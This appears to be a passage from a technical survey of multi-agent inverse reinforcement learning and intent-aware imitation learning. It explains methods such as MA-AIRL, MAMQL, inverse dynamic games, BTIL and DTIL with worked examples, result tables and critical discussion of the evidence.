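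In the example, each recorded first step contributes two terms: the probability of Alice's move given Rob's, and the probability of Rob's move given Alice's. The sum is greatest when the value of matching is $\ln 9$, the correct value. Yu and colleagues prove that, as the number of recordings grows, the pseudolikelihood has a solution that approaches the full likelihood's solution.

Third comes the discriminator. MAGAIL's discriminator can be any classifier. In MA-AIRL it must have the form

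$$D_i=\frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i)+q_i(a_i\mid s)}$$

where $q_i$ is the agent's current learned policy and $f_i$ is the function to learn. High values of $D_i$ mark the demonstrator's behaviour, the reverse of the convention for MAGAIL above. Suppose the learned Rob has become a perfect copy and goes left with probability 0.8. As in MAGAIL, $D_R$ is then 0.5 for both actions, but here that requires $\exp(f_R)=q_R$, so $f_R$ is $\ln0.8=-0.22$ for left and $\ln0.2=-1.61$ for right. The gap between them is 1.39, which is exactly the payoff difference that the inversion found for Rob. The policies train on $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$, which simplifies to $f_i-\log q_i$: the learned score plus a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes.

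What $f_i$ gives at this point is how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and this mixes the reward now with the prospects afterwards. Yu and colleagues therefore split it:

$$f_i(s,a,s')=g_i(s,a)+\gamma\,h_i(s')-h_i(s)$$

$g_i$ is the reward estimate, and the terms in $h_i$ absorb the part that comes only from being in a better or worse position. An example is a bonus for stepping closer to a box, with an equal discounted penalty for stepping away. Adding such terms to the rewards doesn't change the set of equilibria, so they can't be inferred from the recordings. The split is meant to keep them out of $g_i$.

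Yu and colleagues trained MAGAIL and MA-AIRL on 200 recorded games of 50 steps each. In the game of three agents and three landmarks, MAGAIL's average return fell short of the demonstrators' by 9.6 points and MA-AIRL's by 4.3, while random actions fell short by 348. In the speaker and listener game, both methods came within 0.1 points of the demonstrators' average return. The methods differed much more in the rewards they inferred. The table shows the linear correlation between the inferred and true rewards, where 1 is perfect.

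| Game | MAGAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, three landmarks | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Speaker and listener | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Reaching a target past an opponent | 0.445 | 0.694 |

In the landmark game, MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high during training, while MAGAIL's started high and fell, as one would expect if its discriminators tend towards 0.5 everywhere.

A correlation of 0.882 is good evidence that the method finds something close to the rewards the agents were trained on. The correlation of 0.694 in the competitive game leaves about half of the variation in the true rewards unexplained. The demonstrators were all trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards, which favours any method that assumes near-optimal play. A correlation within the original game also doesn't test whether an agent trained on the inferred reward would act sensibly in a changed game, which is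 the method's main promise.

The algorithm also loses part of what its theory provides. As in MAGAIL, the learned policies choose actions independently of one another, and in the published procedure each discriminator receives only its own agent's action. The algorithm therefore again cannot reproduce the half-left, half-right pattern, even with the right value of matching.

### Averaging over the other agents

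Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, noted that MA-AIRL needs a lot of data and that its tests covered only small groups. A later method drops the discriminator altogether. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, return to the averaged formula and learn the average directly. Their method, MAMQL, gives each agent a *marginalised* value function, one with the others' actions averaged out:

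$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

In the matching game, Rob's $\bar Q$ is $1.73\times0.9=1.56$ for left and 0.17 for right. This is all he needs in order to choose, and he doesn't have to consider Alice's options one by one. With her policy held fixed, Rob faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and Haynam and colleagues can apply the objective of IQ-Learn, the single-agent method that did well against MAGAIL in Seo and Unhelkar's experiments. Training goes round the following steps:

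1. Run the current policies, which choose actions in proportion to $\exp(\beta\bar Q_i)$, and store what happens.
2. Work out the reward that $\bar Q_i$ implies at each step, which is the value of the action minus the discounted value of the state it leads to.
3. Adjust $\bar Q_i$ to raise the implied reward on the demonstrated steps while holding down its estimates of value on the agents' own runs.
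4. Fit a reward function over joint actions whose average over the others' actions equals the implied reward.

Haynam and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems for 6. They can only pick up purple gems if both stand on one at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup and both earn 10 points whenever either delivers it. In the third task, four cars at a road junction each earn 2 points for arriving and lose 4 for a collision. The table gives average returns.

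| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| IQ-Learn, one agent at a time | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn with everyone's actions as input | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL's return came close to the demonstrators' in Gems and at the junction, but was only 54% of theirs in the kitchen. It converged after 4,000 to 13,000 practice games, while the second-best method needed 31,000 to 45,000. The squared error of its inferred rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than that of the other methods. In Gems, MAMQL's agents pursued mixed goals, picking up gems of their own colour on the way to the next purple one, while agents trained by IQ-Learn with joint actions went only for the purple gems.

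MA-AIRL did worse than plain cloning in two of the three tasks, which is surprising because it had nearly matched its demonstrators in other games. These tasks require longer sequences of well-timed actions, and adversarial training is hard to tune, so both the harder tasks and the baseline's settings may have contributed. This makes the size of MAMQL's lead somewhat uncertain. The amount of data is also unclear, because the paper measures its recordings in steps in one place and in whole games in another. All the demonstrators were again trained programs, and Haynam and colleagues point out that people have biases that the exponential formula doesn't capture.

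### When an agent cannot see what the others see

The noisy-response formulas take the full state $s$ as input for every agent. In *Dec-AIRL*, Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) tested what happens when agents cannot all observe the full state. Their human demonstrators worked in four pairs, sorting onions from opposite sides of a table. They left good onions on the table and threw blemished ones into a bin. Cameras recorded ten rounds per pair, about 25,000 joint steps in all. A robot arm was then to replace one person in each pair.

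A policy trained by MA-AIRL uses the human partner's judgement of the onion in their hand, because the recordings include it. The robot can't see this judgement while working, so it may guess that the partner will bin an onion and put its own back on the table, just as the partner does the same. Over 2,304 states, MA-AIRL's policies produced 96 such clashes. Dec-AIRL, which bases each agent's policy only on what that agent can observe, produced 27. In five sessions with a real robot arm, the team left an average of two blemished onions on the table with MA-AIRL and one with Dec-AIRL, while pairs of people left none. The difference between the two methods is small and comes from few sessions.

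Dec-AIRL also replaces the private reward functions with one reward for the whole team. Because it changes both the reward and the view, the comparison doesn't show that private goals were the wrong assumption for this task. Suresh and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the limited view.

### Inverse dynamic games

Cars, robots and pedestrians make continuous choices, such as how hard to brake or how far to swerve. Engineers usually describe these agents' goals as a *cost*, the negative of a reward, made up of a few terms such as distance from the goal, effort and closeness to others. The unknowns are the weights on these terms. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) calls the task of finding them an inverse dynamic game.

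A small example shows the idea. Two cyclists ride together. Alone, the first would ride at 20 km/h and the second at 14. Each dislikes both leaving their own pace and being at a different speed from their companion, so cyclist $i$ has the cost

$$J_i=(x_i-d_i)^2+\theta_i\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the actual speed, $d_i$ the preferred speed and $\theta_i$ the unknown weight on staying together. At an equilibrium neither cyclist can lower their cost by a small change of speed, which means that the derivative of $J_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is zero:

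$$(x_i-d_i)+\theta_i\,(x_i-x_j)=0$$

If we see them riding at 17 and 15 km/h, the first cyclist's weight must be $3/2=1.5$ and the second's $1/2=0.5$. Now the first cyclist gets an electric bike and would like to ride at 24 km/h. Solving both equations again gives 19 km/h for her and about 15.7 km/h for her companion. He speeds up although nothing about him has changed. Someone who had studied each cyclist separately would have concluded that he likes to ride at 15 km/h and predicted that he would keep doing so.

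Real problems have many time steps, and the observer sees positions through noisy sensors. Earlier methods put the observed movements into equations like the one above and chose the weights that came closest to satisfying them. This is quick, often no more than a set of linear equations for each agent, but it requires exact measurements of every position and every control input. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, estimate the true movements and the weights together:

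$$\min_{\theta,\,x,\,u}\ \sum_t\big\lVert y_t-h(x_t)\big\rVert^2\qquad\text{such that } (x,u) \text{ is an equilibrium for the weights }\theta$$

Here $y_t$ is the sensor reading at time $t$, $h(x_t)$ is what the sensor would show if the true state were $x_t$, and $u$ contains the agents' control inputs. The equilibrium condition helps fill in what the sensors missed, because few movements both match the readings and make sense for every agent. If the model runs beyond the last observation, the same calculation also predicts what the agents will do next. In simulated traffic, Peters and colleagues recovered preferences such as desired speed and distance to other cars more accurately than the earlier methods.

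To make this feasible, they use a weaker condition than a full equilibrium. It rules out gains from small changes, but an agent might still gain from a large one, such as passing on the other side. The agents in the model also commit to a whole sequence of actions at the start instead of planning to react, although a robot can repeat the calculation as new observations come in. The weights need constraints to rule out the all-zero cost, which fits any recording.

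The type of equilibrium also affects the answer. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give separate procedures for agents who commit in advance, agents who react as they go, and agents who cooperate so well that nobody could do better without someone doing worse. The cyclists show why this is necessary. If they had agreed on their speeds together, 17 and 15 km/h would also be the best compromise for two people who care equally about staying together, with a weight of 0.375 each, and who count the slower rider's comfort three times as heavily as the faster rider's. An observer therefore has to know which kind of interaction took place before interpreting the weights.

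*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) studied how well such weights carry over to a new situation in games with linear motion and quadratic costs. Ren and Kamgarpour recovered the costs of three simulated vehicles crossing a junction without traffic lights, then added errors of size $\varepsilon$ to both these costs and the vehicles' equations of motion. Up to about $\varepsilon=0.075$, the median difference in the vehicles' total cost grew in proportion to the error. Beyond that it grew faster, and at 0.1 the vehicles no longer followed the original crossing paths. One difficulty is that several cost functions produce the same driving in the original vehicles but can produce different driving once the vehicles change.

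Their theorem also guarantees a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$, but the constant can grow exponentially in the square of the number of time steps, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for a long trip. In this setting, goals therefore transfer to modest changes where copied actions don't, such as a vehicle that handles slightly differently, but they may not transfer to a very different vehicle.

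Ren and Kamgarpour separate what an agent wants from what a shared rule forces it to do. A car that turns sharply may be heading for its destination or keeping the required distance from another car. Their method assumes the rule is known and estimates how strongly it constrained each movement. In 100 random three-agent games, the recovered cost functions closely reproduced the original paths.

### Learning individual habits first

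A handful of weighted terms may be too simple for the way people walk or drive, whereas a large neural network trained on whole groups needs a lot of data. Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, divide the work. They first treat every recorded path as if its agent had been alone, and use ordinary imitation learning to obtain a non-interactive policy $\bar\pi_j$, the agent's habit. Then they assume that the agents play a game in which each wants to stay close to its habit and avoid trouble with the others:

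$$J_j=\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_j,\pi_k}[\,\ell\,]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_j\,\Vert\,\bar\pi_j)$$

The first term is the expected loss from interacting with each other agent, for instance from coming too close. The second measures how far the policy has moved from the habit. Only the loss $\ell$ is unknown at this stage. A neural network represents it, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under the game's equilibrium.

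The solution is another noisy best response. With the others' policies fixed, the policy that minimises $J_j$ multiplies the habitual probability of each action by $\exp(-\text{expected loss})$. If an agent would pass on the left with probability 0.8 when alone, and passing on the left now carries an extra expected loss of 1 because someone is coming, the odds of doing so fall from 4 to about 1.47, and the probability to 0.60. The habit accounts for most of the agent's behaviour when nobody is near, so the network only has to learn what the presence of others changes.

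Sun and Murphey trained the method on 50 simulated recordings in which five agents cross a shared space to reach their own goals. In 100 new trials, a robot that used the learned game kept a safer distance from the others than one that followed habit alone, without taking a less efficient route. Its performance came close to that of the policy that had generated the recordings. The result is preliminary, and the test favors the method because the simulated agents were themselves computing solutions to a game. The first stage also has a weakness that a simulation with short encounters may not expose. Its recordings come from agents who were already avoiding one another, so in a place that is always crowded, the learned habit would include some of that avoidance, and the robot might swerve even when nobody is nearby.

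## Intents as hidden states that change as teammates act

If agents' goals never change, any clash between Alice and Rob must be a mistake by one of them. That is a plausible explanation for a single wrong step, but not for a clash that lasts. Suppose Rob is walking to the left-hand box and Alice's best response is to join him, which she does with probability 0.8 at each step. If she walks right for five steps in a row, then under a noisy equilibrium these are five independent mistakes, with probability $0.2^5\approx0.0003$. Suppose instead that Alice has a 20% chance of intending to reach the right-hand box, and that she steps towards her target with probability 0.8. The same walk then has probability $0.2\times0.8^5\approx0.066$, about 200 times as high.

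Such clashes are common in the box game, where they account for 17% of Seo and Unhelkar's human data and 49% of their simulated training data. Seo and Unhelkar argue that real teamwork need not be an equilibrium, since a member who sees a teammate heading elsewhere may or may not change target.

Alternatively, intent can mean an agent's current subgoal. The learner then estimates from the recordings which subgoal each agent had at each step, how the agent acts when it has a given subgoal, and how subgoals change (the intent dynamics). It doesn't have to compute an equilibrium, so it can handle a game with several equilibria. If some pairs go left and others go right, the learner can treat them as having different subgoals. However, the researcher has to list the possible subgoals in advance, and what the learner learns describes only the recorded task.

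### One agent whose subgoal changes

In the simplest version, each demonstrator acts alone. In one task that Seo and Unhelkar used to test IDIL, an agent has to visit several landmarks in any order. From the same spot, one demonstrator walks left and another right. IDIL therefore learns a policy $\pi(a\mid s,x)$ for each subgoal $x$, and intent dynamics $\zeta(x\mid s,x^-)$, where $x^-$ is the subgoal at the previous step.

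Matching the ordinary occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$ isn't enough to find these, because different combinations of policy and dynamics can produce the same movements. IDIL therefore matches two extended measures:

$$\rho(s,a,x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho(s,x,x^-)$$

The measure $\rho(s,a,x)$ gives how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing subgoal $x$. If the agent visited a junction 100 times while heading for the left landmark and turned left 80 times, the probability $\pi$ of turning left there with that subgoal is 0.8. The measure $\rho(s,x,x^-)$ gives how often the agent has subgoal $x$ in state $s$ after having $x^-$ one step earlier. If the agent reached the junction 50 times while heading for the right landmark and switched to the left one 10 times, the probability $\zeta$ of that switch is 0.2. Seo and Unhelkar prove that a model that matches both measures also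 matches the full measure over states, actions, current subgoals and previous subgoals.

Since the recordings usually lack subgoals, IDIL alternates between guessing them and learning from the guesses:

1. Find the most probable sequence of subgoals for each recording under the current policy and dynamics.
2. Run the current model in the environment to see which states, actions and subgoals it produces.
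3. Adjust the policy to bring $\rho(s,a,x)$ closer to the demonstrator's, with the dynamics held fixed.
4. Adjust the dynamics to bring $\rho(s,x,x^-)$ closer, with the policy held fixed. For this step, choosing a subgoal counts as an action.

A recording of 68 steps with five possible subgoals has $5^{68}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible sequences, far too many to try one by one. The best sequence ending in a given subgoal must extend one of the best sequences up to the step before, so the search compares only 25 pairs of old and new subgoals per step, about 1,700 in all. Both adjustments use IQ-Learn. If the updates are small and the estimates of the demonstrator's measures agree closely enough, the mismatch never grows from one round to the next, but the process can still settle on a local optimum.

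The table shows average returns. For each method, it gives the highest average reached during training, which flatters all of them.

| Task | Demonstrators | IQ-Learn without subgoals | IDIL | IDIL with 20% of subgoals labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| Five landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| Box game, recorded people | −67.6 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

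Subgoals help greatly where demonstrators contradict one another, as in the landmark tasks. They don't affect the return in the box game, because one good way of moving the boxes gets as high a return as a mixture of several, but they still help to infer what a person is trying to do. With 20% of the labels, IDIL identified the subgoal correctly in 93% of steps with three landmarks, 83% with five, and 60% in the box game, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

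Seo and Unhelkar also tried learning the policy and the intent dynamics together as one function. This version scored only 4.2 with five landmarks, so separating how an agent acts from how its intent changes seems to help in practice, even though both versions aim to match the same full measure.

### Letting the next subgoal depend on everyone's actions

IDIL gives Rob no intent of his own. BTIL, the earlier algorithm for teams, gives every member a hidden subgoal and its own intent dynamics:

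$$T_i(x_i'\mid s,\,x_i,\,a_1,\dots,a_n,\,s')$$

Here $x_i'$ is agent $i$'s next subgoal, and $s'$ is the next state. The rule depends on what every team member just did, so Rob can change his target in response to Alice's step.

A small calculation shows what this adds. Suppose an observer gives probability 0.8 to Rob wanting the right-hand box, and Alice steps left. Assume that Rob keeps his target if she steps towards it and switches half the time if she steps away. The probability that he wants the right-hand box falls to $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, and the probability that he wants the left one rises to 0.6, all before he responds. If he then steps left, which has probability 0.8 if he wants the left box and 0.2 if he doesn't, the probability that he wants it becomes

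$$\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2}\approx0.86$$

An observer who assumed that Rob's target never changes would have a belief of 0.50 after the same step and couldn't tell whether he now wants the left box or has just slipped.

BTIL learns the policy and dynamics by counting. If every recording had labels, it could count how often Alice took each action in each state while she had each target, and divide by the total. Without labels, it adds fractions to the counts. For example, if it estimates a 0.8 probability that Alice wanted the left box when she walked up, it adds 0.8 to the count for "up while wanting left" and 0.2 to the count for "up while wanting right". It uses the new counts to improve the policy and dynamics, uses those to improve the target probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle. It also starts each count slightly above zero, so that an action missing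 from a small data set is not treated as impossible.

This is a form of *variational inference*. The exact probability distribution over policies, dynamics and hidden targets is too complex to compute, so BTIL searches for the closest approximation that treats the three as independent. It computes the probabilities for each step from the whole recording, including what happened afterwards, so a later lift of the left-hand box is evidence about where Alice was going earlier.

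The weak point is the size of the tables. In the box game, a full table of intent dynamics for one agent would have 1.37 trillion entries and take up about 5 tebibytes. Seo and Unhelkar dropped the next state $s'$ to make the table manageable, which leaves about 35 million entries. But there are 1.4 million combinations of state and joint action, and 200 simulated demonstrations of at most 200 steps can cover fewer than 3% of them. For most situations, the demonstrations therefore give no direct evidence of how Rob responds to Alice, and a table can't generalize from similar states.

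The simulated results suggest that this is a real limitation. Seo and Unhelkar trained BTIL on 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled demonstrations, then measured how often it inferred the wrong subgoal in new recordings, step by step. In some runs they supplied the true intent dynamics. The table below also includes a policy that chooses every action equally often and so does not use the agents' movements.

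| Policy and dynamics | Boxes: Alice | Boxes: Rob | Rubbish bags: Alice | Rubbish bags: Rob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy, no dynamics given | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Uniform policy, true dynamics | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BTIL's policy, true dynamics | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| BTIL's policy, BTIL's dynamics | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The error was as low as, or lower than, BTIL's when the true intent dynamics were given and nothing was known about how the agents act, even though BTIL learned both. Intent dynamics therefore contain much information, and BTIL recovered only part of it. Much of that information may come from events in the task rather than from teammates. For instance, once a pair has lifted a box, each agent's next target is usually a place to put it down.

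BTIL learned the agents' policies much better than cloning or MAGAIL did. Seo and Unhelkar measured the divergence between the learned and true policies, where zero is a perfect match. With the 20 labelled demonstrations alone, BTIL's divergence was 0.07 in the box game and about 0.20 in the game with rubbish bags. Adding the unlabelled demonstrations cut these figures to 0.04 and about 0.05, even when BTIL also had to learn the dynamics. Cloning with the same 20 demonstrations scored 0.15 in the box game, no better than the uniform policy, and MAGAIL scored over 0.20.

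For the human data, 33 people played as Alice with a programmed Rob. They produced 66 recordings of the box game and 99 of the rubbish-bag game, and BTIL trained on two thirds of each. With a fifth of the labels, it chose the wrong subgoal in 20% of steps in the box game and 42% in the rubbish-bag game. With all the labels, the error rates were 14% and 30%. A uniform policy was wrong in 72% and 77% of steps.

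These results show that BTIL can infer people's targets fairly well from a few dozen games, though the interface made this easier. Players could lift or drop an item only at the destination they had marked, and the interface made them mark one about 15 times per box game. Being asked so often may have made people hold to a target more consistently, or reconsider it when they otherwise wouldn't have.

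### Partial views and larger tasks

DTIL (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) combines IDIL's learning method with BTIL's idea of a team. It replaces the tables with neural networks, which can generalize to similar situations, and it lets each agent see only part of the scene. Agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i,x_i)$ and intent dynamics $\zeta_i(x_i\mid o_i,x_i^-)$, where $o_i$ is what it currently observes. In the box game with limited views, $o_i$ contains the agent's position, its last action, and what it can see of the boxes. If the teammate is close enough to see, $o_i$ also contains the teammate's relative position and last action; otherwise those entries are zero.

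Each round of training goes as follows:

1. For each agent separately, find the most probable sequence of subgoals in every recording. If there are labels for part of the data, use them there.
2. Run all the learned agents together in the environment and record their observations, subgoals and actions.
3. Adjust each agent's policy so that its observations, actions and subgoals occur together as often as they do for its demonstrator.
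4. Adjust each agent's intent dynamics so that its changes of subgoal match the demonstrator's in the same way.

The search in step 1 keeps a running score for every possible subgoal:

$$\alpha_t(x)=\log\pi_i(a_i^t\mid o_i^t,x)+\max_{y}\big[\log\zeta_i(x\mid o_i^t,y)+\alpha_{t-1}(y)\big]$$

The score for the subgoal of heading to the left-hand box at step $t$ is high if the agent's action fits that subgoal and if that subgoal is likely to follow a subgoal $y$ that already had a high score. The formula doesn't include any other agent's subgoal.

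DTIL rests on a theorem about what an agent's occupancy measure reveals. Let $\rho_i(o,a,x,x^-)$ be how often agent $i$ has a given combination of observation, action, current subgoal and previous subgoal. If the task and the models of all the other agents are fixed, exactly one policy and one rule of intent dynamics can produce this measure:

$$\zeta_i(x\mid o,x^-)=\frac{\rho_i(o,x,x^-)}{\rho_i(o,x^-)},\qquad \pi_i(a\mid o,x)=\frac{\rho_i(o,a,x)}{\rho_i(o,x)}$$

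Each shorter measure here is the full one added up over the variables it leaves out.

The condition about other agents is necessary because Rob's measure depends on Alice. If she comes to the left-hand box less often, he carries it less often, even if his own rules stay the same. During training all the agents change at once, so the theorem's assumption of fixed teammates doesn't hold yet. Even so, if every agent's measure matches its demonstrator's exactly, every agent has the right policy and dynamics in all the situations the demonstrators reached, because neither formula involves the other agents. The theorem doesn't guarantee that simultaneous training will produce this match.

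DTIL also assumes that each demonstrator chose based only on its own observation and subgoal. If Alice and Rob agreed on a box beforehand, DTIL has the same problem as separate cloning. Its agents draw their starting subgoals separately, so with two equally popular boxes, they clash in half of their games until they see each other and one switches.

### How DTIL performed

Seo and Unhelkar trained DTIL on 50 demonstrations per task. In Multi-Jobs, two workers serve two or three conveyor belts on a ten-by-ten floor, each seeing only two units around them. If both stand at the same belt, they distract each other and neither gets anything done. In the flood task, a pair has to rescue people from four sites, two of which need both rescuers. The table gives average rewards.

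| Task | Demonstrators | Independent IQ-Learn | DTIL | DTIL with 20% of subgoals labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Jobs, two belts | 24.1 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Multi-Jobs, three belts | 28.7 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| Box game, limited views | −99 | −107 | −108 | −99 |
| Flood rescue | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Without labels, DTIL scored about the same as independent learners that have no subgoals, except with two belts, where its results varied widely between runs. Both methods also had a win rate of 0.47 in both StarCraft battles. Those battles are a weak test because the demonstrators were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and had no built-in subgoals. Seo and Unhelkar gave DTIL three subgoals with no preset meaning.

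Reward is a poor measure of imitation when the demonstrators are imperfect. In the flood task, both methods earned more than the demonstrators, so they must have behaved differently. When DTIL was given some of the labels, its reward fell from 5.4 to 4.9, which is better for simulating a real rescue team because it is closer to the demonstrators' 4.6.

Subgoal inference gives more direct evidence. A learner needs labels to match its own numbered subgoals to the real ones. With 20% of the labels, the methods identified each agent's subgoal in the following shares of steps.

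| Task | Guessing | BTIL | DTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Jobs, two belts | 0.50 | not applicable | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Multi-Jobs, three belts | 0.33 | not applicable | 0.78 and 0.72 |
| Box game, limited views | 0.25 | 0.90 and 0.91 | 0.78 and 0.78 |
| Flood rescue | 0.25 | 0.53 and 0.62 | 0.61 and 0.57 |

BTIL can't handle Multi-Jobs, where positions vary continuously. It inferred subgoals clearly better than DTIL in the box game and about as well in the flood task. Yet when BTIL's agents had to act for themselves, they scored −150 in the box game, the same as cloned agents, and only 0.6 in the flood task. The situations in a recording are much like those in the training data, but an agent that acts for itself soon reaches new ones, for which BTIL's tables have no entries. A system that only watches a team could therefore do well with BTIL if the task is small, but one that has to replace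 a team member needs something like DTIL.

### How a teammate's intent enters the model

IDIL left open how to handle agents whose intents influence one another. In both BTIL and DTIL, Alice's subgoal can influence Rob's only through her visible behaviour. For example, if Alice steps left because she wants the left-hand box, Rob sees the step and changes his target.

As a result, an observer who has the whole recording gets the same answers whether they infer Alice's and Rob's subgoals separately or together. In BTIL and DTIL, the starting subgoals are independent, and every later link between the subgoals passes through recorded actions and observations. Once the observer has taken these into account, Alice's subgoal gives no further evidence about Rob's. In the earlier example, the starting intents were correlated, so Alice's hidden target was evidence about Rob's even after the observer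 had seen both of them move.

Inferring each agent's subgoals separately takes far less computation than inferring them jointly. With five agents and four possible subgoals each, separate inference compares $4^2=16$ pairs of old and new subgoals per agent at each time step, for a total of $5\times16=80$. If any combination of subgoals could lead to any other, joint inference would have to compare $4^5=1{,}024$ combinations before the step with as many after it, for a total of $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ comparisons. BTIL's training procedure is written in this joint form, and its computation grows accordingly, although its assumptions make the joint table unnecessary. After training, Seo and Unhelkar infer each member's subgoals separately.

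Inferring each agent's intent separately is less accurate when something outside the recording links the intents. The agents may have agreed on a plan beforehand, or one may have nodded or called out while the recording kept only positions and actions. Alice's subgoal would then be evidence about Rob's even after accounting for everything in the recording. DTIL also models agents as having little memory. If Rob sees Alice heading left and then loses sight of her, the sighting affects his later choices only if it changed his subgoal or position when he saw her.

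There is also little evidence that the learned dynamics capture even the influence that the models allow. In Multi-Jobs, Seo and Unhelkar wrote the demonstrators' rule by hand, so that a worker who sees the teammate picks a new target at random from all the belts. Seeing the teammate prompts the worker to choose again, but where the teammate is going has no effect on the choice. If both workers pick again at the same moment with three belts available, they end up with the same target a third of the time, just as they would if they had not seen each other. A model could learn this rule perfectly even if the only information it received about the teammate was whether it was in view.

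The other tests don't settle the matter. To show what DTIL's agents had learned about each subgoal, Seo and Unhelkar set everything about the teammate to zero, which removes the teammate's influence instead of measuring it. They also had two agents cross paths and drew the results of five runs. After meeting, DTIL's agents took varied paths, as the demonstrators did, while a rival method's agents nearly always took the same ones. This is encouraging, but random choice would also produce varied paths. The accuracy figures average over all steps, including those where the agents can't see each other.

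One comparison across papers comes closer. IDIL and BTIL were both trained on 44 human recordings of the box game, with a fifth of the labels, and tested on 22 others. BTIL, which takes Rob's actions into account when predicting the player's next target, identified the current target correctly in 80% of steps. IDIL, which predicts the next target from only the state and the current target, did so in 60%. But BTIL also beat DTIL by 12 percentage points in simulated box games where both could use the teammate's last action, so much of BTIL's lead over IDIL probably comes from tables working better than networks in small tasks.

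A direct test would train two versions of the same model, one without teammate information in its intent dynamics, and compare how well they predict subgoals just after a meeting. Researchers could also pair people with a programmed Alice who goes left in half of the games and right in the others, and check whether the model predicts how many people switch. The BTIL and DTIL papers report neither test.

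### Partners whose strategy shifts between encounters

Some intents change more slowly. A driver may keep to one plan for the whole of a merge and choose another the next day, after seeing how the other cars behaved. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, study partners of this kind. The partner has a hidden strategy $z$ for each encounter and updates it before the next one, partly in response to what the learning robot did:

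$$z^{k+1}\sim f(z^k,\ \text{what happened in encounter } k)$$

In one of their tasks, a robot has to block another robot's shots. The opponent aims away from the robot's last block. A robot that treats each encounter as new can only react, but one that has learned $f$ can choose its current block partly for its effect on the next shot. Over repeated encounters, the robot learned to get its opponent to aim where the robot could block best.

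This is reinforcement learning, not imitation, because the robot has its own reward and learns by playing. Its advantage over a system that has only recordings is that it can vary its own behaviour and see whether the partner's next strategy changes in response, which is much the same as the experiment with a steered Alice.

The rule $f$ can change too, for instance when a new partner arrives who reacts differently. In the experiments of *RILI* (2022), the partner had a 1% chance of being replaced after each encounter, and the robot was never told when this happened. In one simulated task, the partner stood on a circle. One type of partner moved clockwise if the robot ended the encounter outside the circle, and anticlockwise otherwise. Other types reacted differently, so the same strategy and encounter could lead to different next strategies. The robot had to work out the current partner's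 rule from several past encounters, and it still learned to influence partners whose rules changed. BTIL and DTIL don't model such changes, because they learn one fixed rule of intent dynamics per team member.

### Coaching a team from a learned model

A model of hidden subgoals can also help the people it describes. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, turn BTIL into a coach called TIC. In one of their simulations, a police officer and a firefighter must rescue people after a flood. Repairing a bridge takes both of them, but each can see the other only nearby or at landmarks, so they may set off for different bridges and wait there alone. The coach can observe the whole map but not either member's intent.

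TIC first learns a model of the team from past missions, some of them with labelled subgoals. During a new mission it estimates each member's current subgoal from their movements, and then decides whether to recommend subgoals that fit together. Since frequent messages distract people, each one has a cost $c$, and the coach tries to maximise

$$J=\sum_t(r_t-c\,z_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $z_t$ is 1 if the coach sends a message and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the two are heading for different bridges, and a clash would cost the team six points. A message that resolves it is then worth $0.7\times6=4.2$ points on average, and the coach should send it only if $c$ is lower than that.

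The intent dynamics determine how long a clash would last without help. If the firefighter is about to see the police officer turn off towards the other bridge and would follow, a message would help very little. A coach with a poor model of these dynamics would send unnecessary messages, or stay silent when the two would not resolve the clash themselves. In four simulated settings, Seo and colleagues found that TIC's messages improved team performance and that it could balance their benefits against their drawbacks.

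*Socratic* describes a coach for teams that include people. When the coach detects that members' intents are incompatible, it prompts them to pause, think about their plan and consider a suggestion. In a randomised controlled trial with two-member teams on the box and flood tasks, it significantly improved performance with few interventions, and participants found it helpful and trustworthy. This is good evidence that the estimates of current subgoals are accurate enough to be useful, but weaker evidence for the intent dynamics, since a prompt to stop and agree on a plan can help even when it is poorly timed.

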